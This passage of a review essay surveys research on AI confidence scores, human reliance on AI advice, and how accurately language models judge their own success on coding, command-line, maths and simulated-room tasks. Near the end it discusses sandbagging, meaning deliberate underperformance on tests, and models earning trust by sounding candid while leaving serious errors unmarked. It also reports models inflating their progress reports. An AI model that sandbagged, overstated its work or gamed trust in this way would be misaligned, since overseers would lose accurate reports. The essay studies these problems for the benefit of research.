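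Li and colleagues found the opposite result with a less accurate AI. Their participants also identified cities from photographs, but the AI was right 70% of the time and people working alone were right 65% of the time. When the AI's average confidence was 70%, its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. When the average was 80%, the gain was only 7.2 points, because people accepted more wrong answers. When the AI understated its confidence, with an average of 60%, people rejected more right answers and gained 6.5 points.

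### When calibrated scores conflict with a person's own judgement

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* offers a different explanation of why calibrated scores can help less than expected. Even people who read probabilities perfectly can have difficulty using the scores when they have information that the system lacks.

Suppose a treatment has serious side effects, so it is worth giving only if it has more than a 70% chance of helping. An AI scores 100 patients at 40% and another 100 at 60%. Before seeing the score, a doctor examines each patient and is either hopeful or doubtful.

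| AI's score | Doctor's view | Patients | Patients the treatment would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Hopeful | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 40% | Doubtful | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| 60% | Hopeful | 60 | 39 (65%) |
| 60% | Doubtful | 40 | 21 (53%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the treatment would help 40 of the 100 patients it scored at 40% and 60 of the 100 it scored at 60%. The doctor's opinion is also informative. But among the patients the doctor is hopeful about, the best policy is to treat those scored at 40% and not those scored at 60%. This could happen if the doctor is hopeful about a low-scoring patient only after noticing something that isn't in the records, but bases hope about a high-scoring patient mostly on the same records the AI used. No sensible doctor would guess this policy, because anyone who treats a patient they are hopeful about at 40% would expect to treat one at 60% too.

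The paper's condition, human alignment, requires that the chance of a good outcome never go down when the person's confidence, the AI's confidence or both go up. In the example, that chance falls from 80% to 65%, so the scores are not aligned.

Developers can fix this by calibrating the scores separately for each level of human confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the screen would display 80%, 30%, 65% or 53%, and the doctor could simply treat every patient with a score above 70%. These scores are still accurate, but the system has to know the doctor's opinion before it can display one. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) likewise attributes the failure of ordinary calibration to information that only the person has.

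This theory shows why calibration may not be enough, but it doesn't explain why exaggeration helped. Alignment depends only on the order of the scores, and Vodrahalli and colleagues' distortion preserves that order, so it left any misalignment unchanged. The benefit more likely came from people following an adviser that was better than they were.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on 15,063 answers from the same four tasks, all with unexaggerated advice. For each task, the table shows the largest violation of alignment and the AUROC of three sets of confidence ratings, which measures how well each set separated the two possible answers.

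| Task | Largest violation | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1.3 points | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Paintings | 5.8 points | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 22.4 points | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Income | 29.8 points | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with advice beat the AI only on cities, where alignment was best. The researchers take this as support for the theory but advise caution because the tasks differ in other ways. The other results in the table are a further reason for caution. People with advice almost matched the AI on income, where alignment was worst, and fell furthest short of it on paintings, where alignment was second best.

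Their later card game, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, is a better test. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When their first guess was poor, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups saw different cards, which could have affected their choices in other ways.

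For a cleaner comparison, the researchers recalibrated only the AI's scores for the group with the worst alignment and kept that group's cards the same. The largest alignment violation fell from 20 points to 12, and players made the best guess about two points more often. The gain was small, but it came without overstating the AI's confidence.

Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn to use. If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI can display 100 scores, then without alignment the person may have to learn the best decision for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs for the AI's score, one for each level of their own confidence.

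In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that the total loss from not knowing the best policy can be at least proportional to √(H × B × T), where T is the number of decisions, H the number of human confidence levels and B the number of AI confidence levels. Under perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps this loss to about √(H × T × log T), however many confidence levels the AI uses. The proof assumes that the person learns the correct answer after every decision.

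### Learning to correct a miscalibrated machine

If people can learn what a machine's confidence scores mean, exaggeration should lose its effect over time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials to learn this. In a variation on their earlier dot task, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence score, then judged whether the AI was right. The dot colours were actually equally common, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants got feedback after every trial.

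| AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first ten trials | Accuracy in the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

At first, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%, about the same as with the standard AI. Li and Steyvers counted participants as failing to learn the pattern if they scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials. With reversed confidence, 44% failed, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

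Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula much like the one that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to exaggerate confidence:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its scores. After each trial, both change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. With the average values for the overconfident AI, a person shown a score of 60% would expect the AI to be right about 70% of the time at the start and about 32% of the time after 50 trials. The AI was almost always wrong at that score, so people had lowered their expectations, but not enough.

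The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time, because the confidence scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped. Participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's, and they got feedback immediately.

Without feedback, people may not learn how reliable an AI model is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from AI models over repeated conversations. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when they were told the right answers. Otherwise, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

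### Confidence that points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) present their results in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* as a warning against distorting confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone, and the simulated AI was right on half. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

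The researchers call the AI calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and by two points on the miscalibrated ones. An index of how readily people gave up a right answer for wrong advice was 0.14 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.46 on the miscalibrated ones. An index of how readily they rejected right advice after a wrong first answer was 0.54 on the calibrated puzzles and 6.29 on the miscalibrated ones.

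These effects are large, but we can learn little from them about exaggeration, which raises confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. On the miscalibrated puzzles, confidence was high for wrong answers and low for right ones, as in Li and Steyvers' reversed condition. The results mostly show that people follow confident advice and doubt hesitant advice, whether or not it is right. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty.

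### What exaggeration might cost

Vodrahalli and colleagues measured accuracy, people's confidence in their answers and how often they changed them. They did not test whether exaggerating the AI's confidence affected trust over time or people's use of the AI on other tasks. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the AI's displayed confidence was too high. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not currently suitable for practical use.

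Li and colleagues found that people who weren't told their AI was overconfident trusted it about as much as others trusted the calibrated one. In a second experiment, the researchers disclosed the overconfidence and gave feedback during practice. Average trust in the accuracy of the AI's predictions was then 4.4, compared with 5.2 without the disclosure and feedback, although the AI was just as accurate. The same treatment did not significantly reduce trust in a calibrated AI. People who learn that an AI overstates its confidence may therefore start to doubt its answers as well as its confidence scores.

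The best evidence on other tasks comes from *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI with confidence scores, judged whether each was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They learned the result of each bet immediately. For some participants, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had high confidence scores. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group. Over the remaining 45 questions, they earned 4.0 cents per question and the control group earned 5.2, although the AI was equally good for both groups on those questions.

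When the confident errors were all in one subject, such as mathematics, people also bet less on the other, such as trivia. Average bets fell by 0.9 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.5 cents in the other, and both drops were significant.

Five confident errors in a row are more jarring than errors scattered through normal use, and a single confident error had no significant effect. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. People were betting on their own judgement of the AI, so a low bet could mean that they were unsure how to read its scores. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with Vodrahalli's result, because Vodrahalli's experiment did not follow the effects of miscalibration over time.

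Exaggerated confidence scores could also make people too sure of answers they later give alone. According to a summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions followed an AI's stated confidence, and that people who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more sure of themselves after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

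Ordinary satisfaction surveys might not detect any of these harms. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. Advice with high confidence averaged 2.48 and advice with low confidence 1.87, while calibrated and miscalibrated advice differed by only 0.12. A developer who relied on such ratings would have a reason to raise the displayed confidence whether or not the accuracy of the answers justified it.

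To find out whether exaggerating the AI's confidence is worth it, researchers would need to run Vodrahalli's comparison for longer, give some participants feedback, and then move everyone to a new task. The short-term gain is likely to last longest where people never learn the right answers. But those people would also be unlikely to notice if the AI became less accurate, and the exaggerated scores would then lead them to accept more of its errors.

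## What this implies for how language models represent their abilities

An assistant built on a language model often makes claims about its own abilities. It may say that it can fix a bug, that it has now fixed it, or that a lawyer should check the contract it has drafted. In HRL's experiments, better requests for help raised trust and team accuracy although the classifier's labels were no more accurate. For that result to carry over to assistants, and to agents that work through long tasks with software tools, four premises have to hold:

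1. The model's self-assessment is accurate enough to separate its successes from its failures.
2. What it says concerns the case at hand, not just the model in general.
3. People understand the statement and act on it.
4. People can do better than the model on the cases it hands over.

### Predicting success before starting

HRL's classifier had already chosen a label when the system decided whether to request help, whereas an agent that says "I can do this" is predicting its success before it tries. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than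 weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Models show the same overconfidence on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files, then had a second copy of each model judge the finished work. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had models predict their success at command-line jobs such as configuring systems and processing data. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, estimate its chance on each, and then attempt them.

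| Model | Task | Time of estimate | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Programming | After | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | After | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | After | 77% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line jobs | Before | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Command-line jobs | Before | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line jobs | Before | about 80% | 42% |
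| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematics problems | Before | 62% | 10% |

The predictions for command-line jobs come from adding the reported gap to the reported success rate.

The mathematics gap partly reflects the selection of problems, because any list of only a forecaster's high estimates will contain many overestimates. The estimates were still informative. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five (7%) of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way because the model solved only nine problems. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which problems to give the model first, but anyone who took them literally would have expected 54 solutions instead of nine.

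Models that predict the same chance of success can also have very different success rates. On one command-line job, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

Some models are much better calibrated on other tests. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the smallest gap. So a developer who finds that an assistant is well calibrated on questions can't assume that its predictions about long jobs are equally good.

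Overconfidence leads models to accept work they should decline. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures to decline more contracts, which raised their profits, although they barely improved at telling feasible contracts from impossible ones. Some other models kept accepting contracts. All the models decided sensibly given their own estimates of success, so the bad decisions came from those estimates. An agent that uses the same estimates to decide when to ask for help will ask too rarely.

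### Judging work in progress

Kaddour and colleagues found no sign that a second copy of the model judged code changes better after seeing them, though seeing the work should make it easier to judge. The copy's AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 when it saw only the task and the existing code, and between 0.51 and 0.58 when it also saw the finished changes. The differences were not significant. In one case, its estimate of success rose from 45% to 82% after it saw a plausible-looking change that then failed.

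Telling the copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates and made them better calibrated. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 42 points to 30. But the estimates fell by about as much for good work (11 points) as for bad (12 points), so the instruction made the model sound more cautious without making it better at finding failures. Rescaling the original estimates would have cut the gap to one point. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more for bad work than for good, which would be a real improvement, but those differences could be due to chance.

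Estimates made partway through a task were no better. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell at least as much on tasks where the model succeeded as on tasks where it failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working model itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to consider signs of confusion.

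Newer models make similar mistakes. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated rooms, such as finding and eating bread or mopping up a stain. The simulation sometimes made an action go wrong without an error message. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points. In one case, the bread fell to the floor, and the model took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten it. The model reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was in plain view.

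Confidence scores given before starting a task distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87, although success was probably easier to predict because the tasks varied from simple gestures to multi-step chores. The AUROC was lower, from 0.53 to 0.83, for judgements about whether the last action had changed anything.

Rescaling improved calibration for every model and every kind of judgement. The most striking improvement, in Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgements about its last action, was also the least useful. Rescaling cut the calibration gap to 0.03 points by pushing every score into the same narrow band, so the scores gave a person almost no help in choosing which reports to check.

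### Confidence that fails in one subject

A confidence score can work well across a mix of subjects and fail completely in one of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 ways of measuring the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Some used the model's stated confidence, and others used how often it gave the same answer over 20 attempts. On 191 questions from eight sources, the best method had an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On 306 transcripts in which the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, every method scored about 0.5.

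The comparison of 39 methods was less thorough than it sounds. Twenty of the methods were rescaled versions of five others, and rescaling barely changes how answers rank. Only 30 of the 306 transcripts had the 20 separate attempts that most of the methods need. The firmest result is the AUROC of 0.51 for the model's overall stated confidence, which was available for all 306 transcripts. The 0.81 may overstate how well the method works, because some of the eight sources were far harder than others, and a method can do well just by assigning lower scores to the hard sources.

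GPT-5-mini was right about 77% of the time on the suspicious-behaviour transcripts, so a person could reasonably have relied on it to some extent. But they could not have used its confidence scores to identify the roughly 23% of answers that needed a second look. This is a problem for using such scores to supervise AI systems, because deception is among the things supervisors most need to catch.

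### Experts and AI teammates in a trivia contest

Four recent studies looked at how people work with AI systems of this kind, but none varied only the system's statements about itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary use. It studied 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, who competed in 24 matches with AI teammates. The 16 AI agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so the study did not hold accuracy fixed.

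Teams in the contest made two kinds of decision. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer on its own unless the team had muted it beforehand. On others, the team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final one. On these questions, teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% of the time after. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

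The confidence scores contributed little to this success. When teams revised an answer, they mostly cited agreement between the AIs (55%) or their own knowledge (35%). They cited a confidence score in only 2% of decisions, and those decisions were right 52% of the time, compared with 92% for decisions based on their own knowledge. The 52% is based on a few dozen decisions at most, but the scores were probably a poor guide, because different people had built the agents and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%.

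Gor and colleagues report that teams had low average rates of over-reliance (1.7%) and under-reliance (3.9%) on the AIs. But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's own mistake. A model's agreement can therefore act as a confidence signal even if its output includes no statement of confidence, and here it misled people badly.

Teams also took time to judge when an AI should answer alone, even though their members were experts who could see the AI's mistakes as they happened. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting the AIs than they would have by leaving them on, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment in hindsight.

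The study shows that a team can do well with poor confidence scores, though conditions were favourable because the question writers aimed for questions on which people and AIs would fail in different places. It can't show what better scores would have done, because the researchers did not assign scores at random. They also did not collect trust ratings.

### Expectations that carry over between tasks

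A classifier does one job, so people can learn how good it is. An assistant may check grammar, plan a trip and identify an object in a photograph within ten minutes, and be much better at one of these tasks than another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten rounds of each of those tasks, with an AI scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on pictures. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

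People probably carried their impression of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about three points higher. Some of this could come from people who rate everything highly. But the order of the tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next estimate when the analysis left out people's own earlier ratings.

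Within a task, people revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. People who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also found that people responded weakly to evidence of a tool's errors in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. If people expected the same success rate, the chance was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but average bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. People had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they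 may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

In the main comparison, average bids did not differ significantly between a tool that made errors on simple diagrams and one that made errors on complex ones. People apparently don't mark a tool down much for failing at easy things. But average bids don't show whether people bid more for the kinds of diagram that the tool drew well, as they would if they understood its limits.

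Neither experiment included a tool that described its own limits, but people were slow to work out the limits for themselves, so such descriptions could be valuable. The experiments also suggest that a statement about one task will affect how much people rely on the tool for other tasks. For example, an assistant that correctly says it is bad at grammar may lose some of the trust it deserves with pictures.

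### Whether people do better on what the model hands over

HRL's participants could label almost any photograph correctly, but people asked to take over from a language model often lack that advantage. Xu and colleagues collected answers from 420 people to questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. On the questions used to compare people with GPT-5-mini, the majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy.

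The best practical rule used both sides' confidence and reached 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone. The study was too small to tell a gain of that size from chance. The researchers used stored model responses, so the model's accuracy was the same under every rule.

The model was right on 37.7% of the questions on which it was least confident, so its low confidence was justified. But people working alone were right on only 28.4% of them. If the model had said "I need help" and simply let someone take over, the final answers would have been worse.

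Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on questions it got wrong. So people mostly gained by adopting the model's right answers and did not clearly get better at catching its errors.

The participants were not specialists, and a physicist might have answered many of the physics questions correctly. The quiz players in the trivia contest corrected many of the AI's mistakes. Whether a request for help is useful therefore depends on who receives it, and an assistant used by millions of people often can't know who that is.

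A model can also ask for help with part of a task instead of handing over all of it. An agent might need a password, a missing file or a decision about what the user prefers, and the user can supply these without being better at the task. But people can only give useful help if the model asks for the right thing. Xu and colleagues tried something similar by having the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and pass a fifth of those to people. On a set of 20 factual questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, a difference of two questions. On 17 transcripts about suspicious behaviour, accuracy was zero. The model had asked about the content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

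### What developers ask models to say

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and counts needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI ranked answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

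If each step down that ranking loses one point, hedging a right answer loses a point and hedging a wrong answer gains one. A model that hedges every answer therefore scores higher than one that never hedges only if it is wrong more than half the time. A model that hedges mainly its wrong answers scores higher than either.

A blanket disclaimer that an assistant can make mistakes may remind new users to be careful, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. In the income-prediction experiment, a general statement of accuracy also did little to improve people's scores.

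"I may be wrong about the dosage, because I found two sources that disagree" is much more useful than a general warning because it points to a particular claim that the reader can check. But a rule requiring such statements can't give a model the ability to judge where it may be wrong. For example, no wording would have made GPT-5-mini's confidence useful on the suspicious-behaviour transcripts.

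### Long answers and late results

Correctness is harder to define for much of what people ask of language models than for deciding whether a photograph shows a ship. Even in mathematics, Khaitan and colleagues had to make judgement calls. The model answered 11 of the 92 problems that were still open when it gave its estimates. Two of those answers took advantage of conditions the researchers had left out of their wording, and did not solve the problems mathematicians had in mind. Counting them as successes lowers the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.66. The quality of a model's self-assessment therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as success.

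Confidence is also harder to express for long answers. If a report makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An assistant could truthfully say that it is 95% confident in each claim or 36% confident in the whole report, and readers would react very differently. They couldn't tell from either figure which claim to check. A percentage is even less useful for an essay or a business plan, because its quality depends on more than its individual claims.

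Showing people what an answer is based on may work better than giving them a confidence percentage. In the trivia contest, people abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This is only a correlation, since agents that cited clues may also have given better answers. But readers can check a cited clue without knowing how well calibrated the model is.

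People also need to find out whether a model's statements about itself were right. HRL's participants learned this after every photograph, and Biswas and colleagues gave feedback after every round, but people still revised their estimates too slowly. The user of a real assistant may not learn for months that a contract has a flaw, and by then they will hardly remember how confident the assistant sounded. Earlier experiments showed that without feedback, people may not notice even when a model is always wrong.

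A developer could have a coding assistant show, for each type of job, how many of the jobs it had called easy later passed their tests. That would give people a record to go by when results can be checked, but it would not help with advice that nobody ever checks.

### Understating ability

A model that says it needs help with a job it would have done correctly causes an unnecessary takeover, and the person may do the job worse. Understating ability is therefore as much an error of self-assessment as overstating it. One common measure, the Brier score, treats the two alike. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a model states a probability s and its true chance of success is q, the expected score is

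q(1 − q) + (s − q)²

The second term is the penalty for a wrong estimate. It is 0.09 when a model's estimate is 60% and the true value is 90%, or the reverse.

Underconfidence and overconfidence rarely harm the user equally. Needless doubt about a recipe wastes a minute, while false confidence about a drug interaction could kill someone. This is a reason for people to set different confidence thresholds for different tasks, but they can do so only if the model's estimates are unbiased. If the model lowers its estimates to be safe and the user then adds a safety margin, they correct for the same risk twice.

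Language models currently overstate their abilities much more often than they understate them. Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of estimates for failed tasks were at or above 70%, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. There are exceptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident late in its programming tasks, as were several models in the simulated rooms when they reported that an action had changed nothing. Lowering all of a model's estimates would make these cases worse.

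A model might also understate its ability by sandbagging, which Barkan and colleagues discuss. A sandbagging model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test, perhaps to avoid restrictions. To hit a chosen score, it has to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would fail more often than it had planned, and its unexpectedly low score might reveal the sandbagging. Better self-assessment would make sandbagging harder to detect. It would also help an agent carrying out a cyberattack avoid the steps most likely to fail and expose it. These are risks of making models better at judging their own abilities, although an agent that can't foresee its failures is also a hazard in ordinary work.

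### Whether training for trust would reward looking candid

HRL's result could lead developers to train assistants to increase people's trust in them. A model can earn that trust by being accurate about itself, but it can do so more easily by just sounding candid. It could add modest phrases to its answers and admit small faults while leaving its serious errors unmarked.

In the trivia contest, Gor and colleagues looked at which features of an AI's explanation predicted that its answer was right and which predicted that people would choose it. Right answers tended to come with explanations that showed coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, while people tended to choose explanations that contained quotations and repeated the question's wording. Grounding in specific evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. A model trained on people's choices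 could therefore learn to quote more without becoming right more often.

Judging a model by its calibration alone has a similar flaw. GPT-5.2 Codex would have earned a higher reward for calibration when instructed to look for bugs, although the instruction made it no better at finding failures.

The obvious remedy is to reward models for how well their statements match outcomes rather than for how people react. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of success, and the score improves if the model can tell which cases will succeed. This works only if the model can't affect its score except through its prediction. An agent that predicts failure can make the prediction come true by not trying, so developers also have to reward success at the task.

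This remedy needs outcomes that someone can check. These are common for code that can be tested and proofs that a computer can verify, but rare for conversations in which an assistant may be deceiving its user, where GPT-5-mini's confidence was useless. Training on outcomes will therefore probably improve self-assessment fastest on tasks like coding and proofs, where people need it least because they can already check the results.

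Researchers could measure how much trust comes just from sounding candid. They would show everyone the same answers, but one group would see the model's real statements of confidence, a second would see those statements shuffled among the answers, and a third would see none. The shuffled statements would sound as candid as the real ones but carry no information about which answers were right. If they raised trust as much as the real ones did, a developer who trained a model for trust would be rewarding it for sounding candid, whether or not its statements of confidence were informative.
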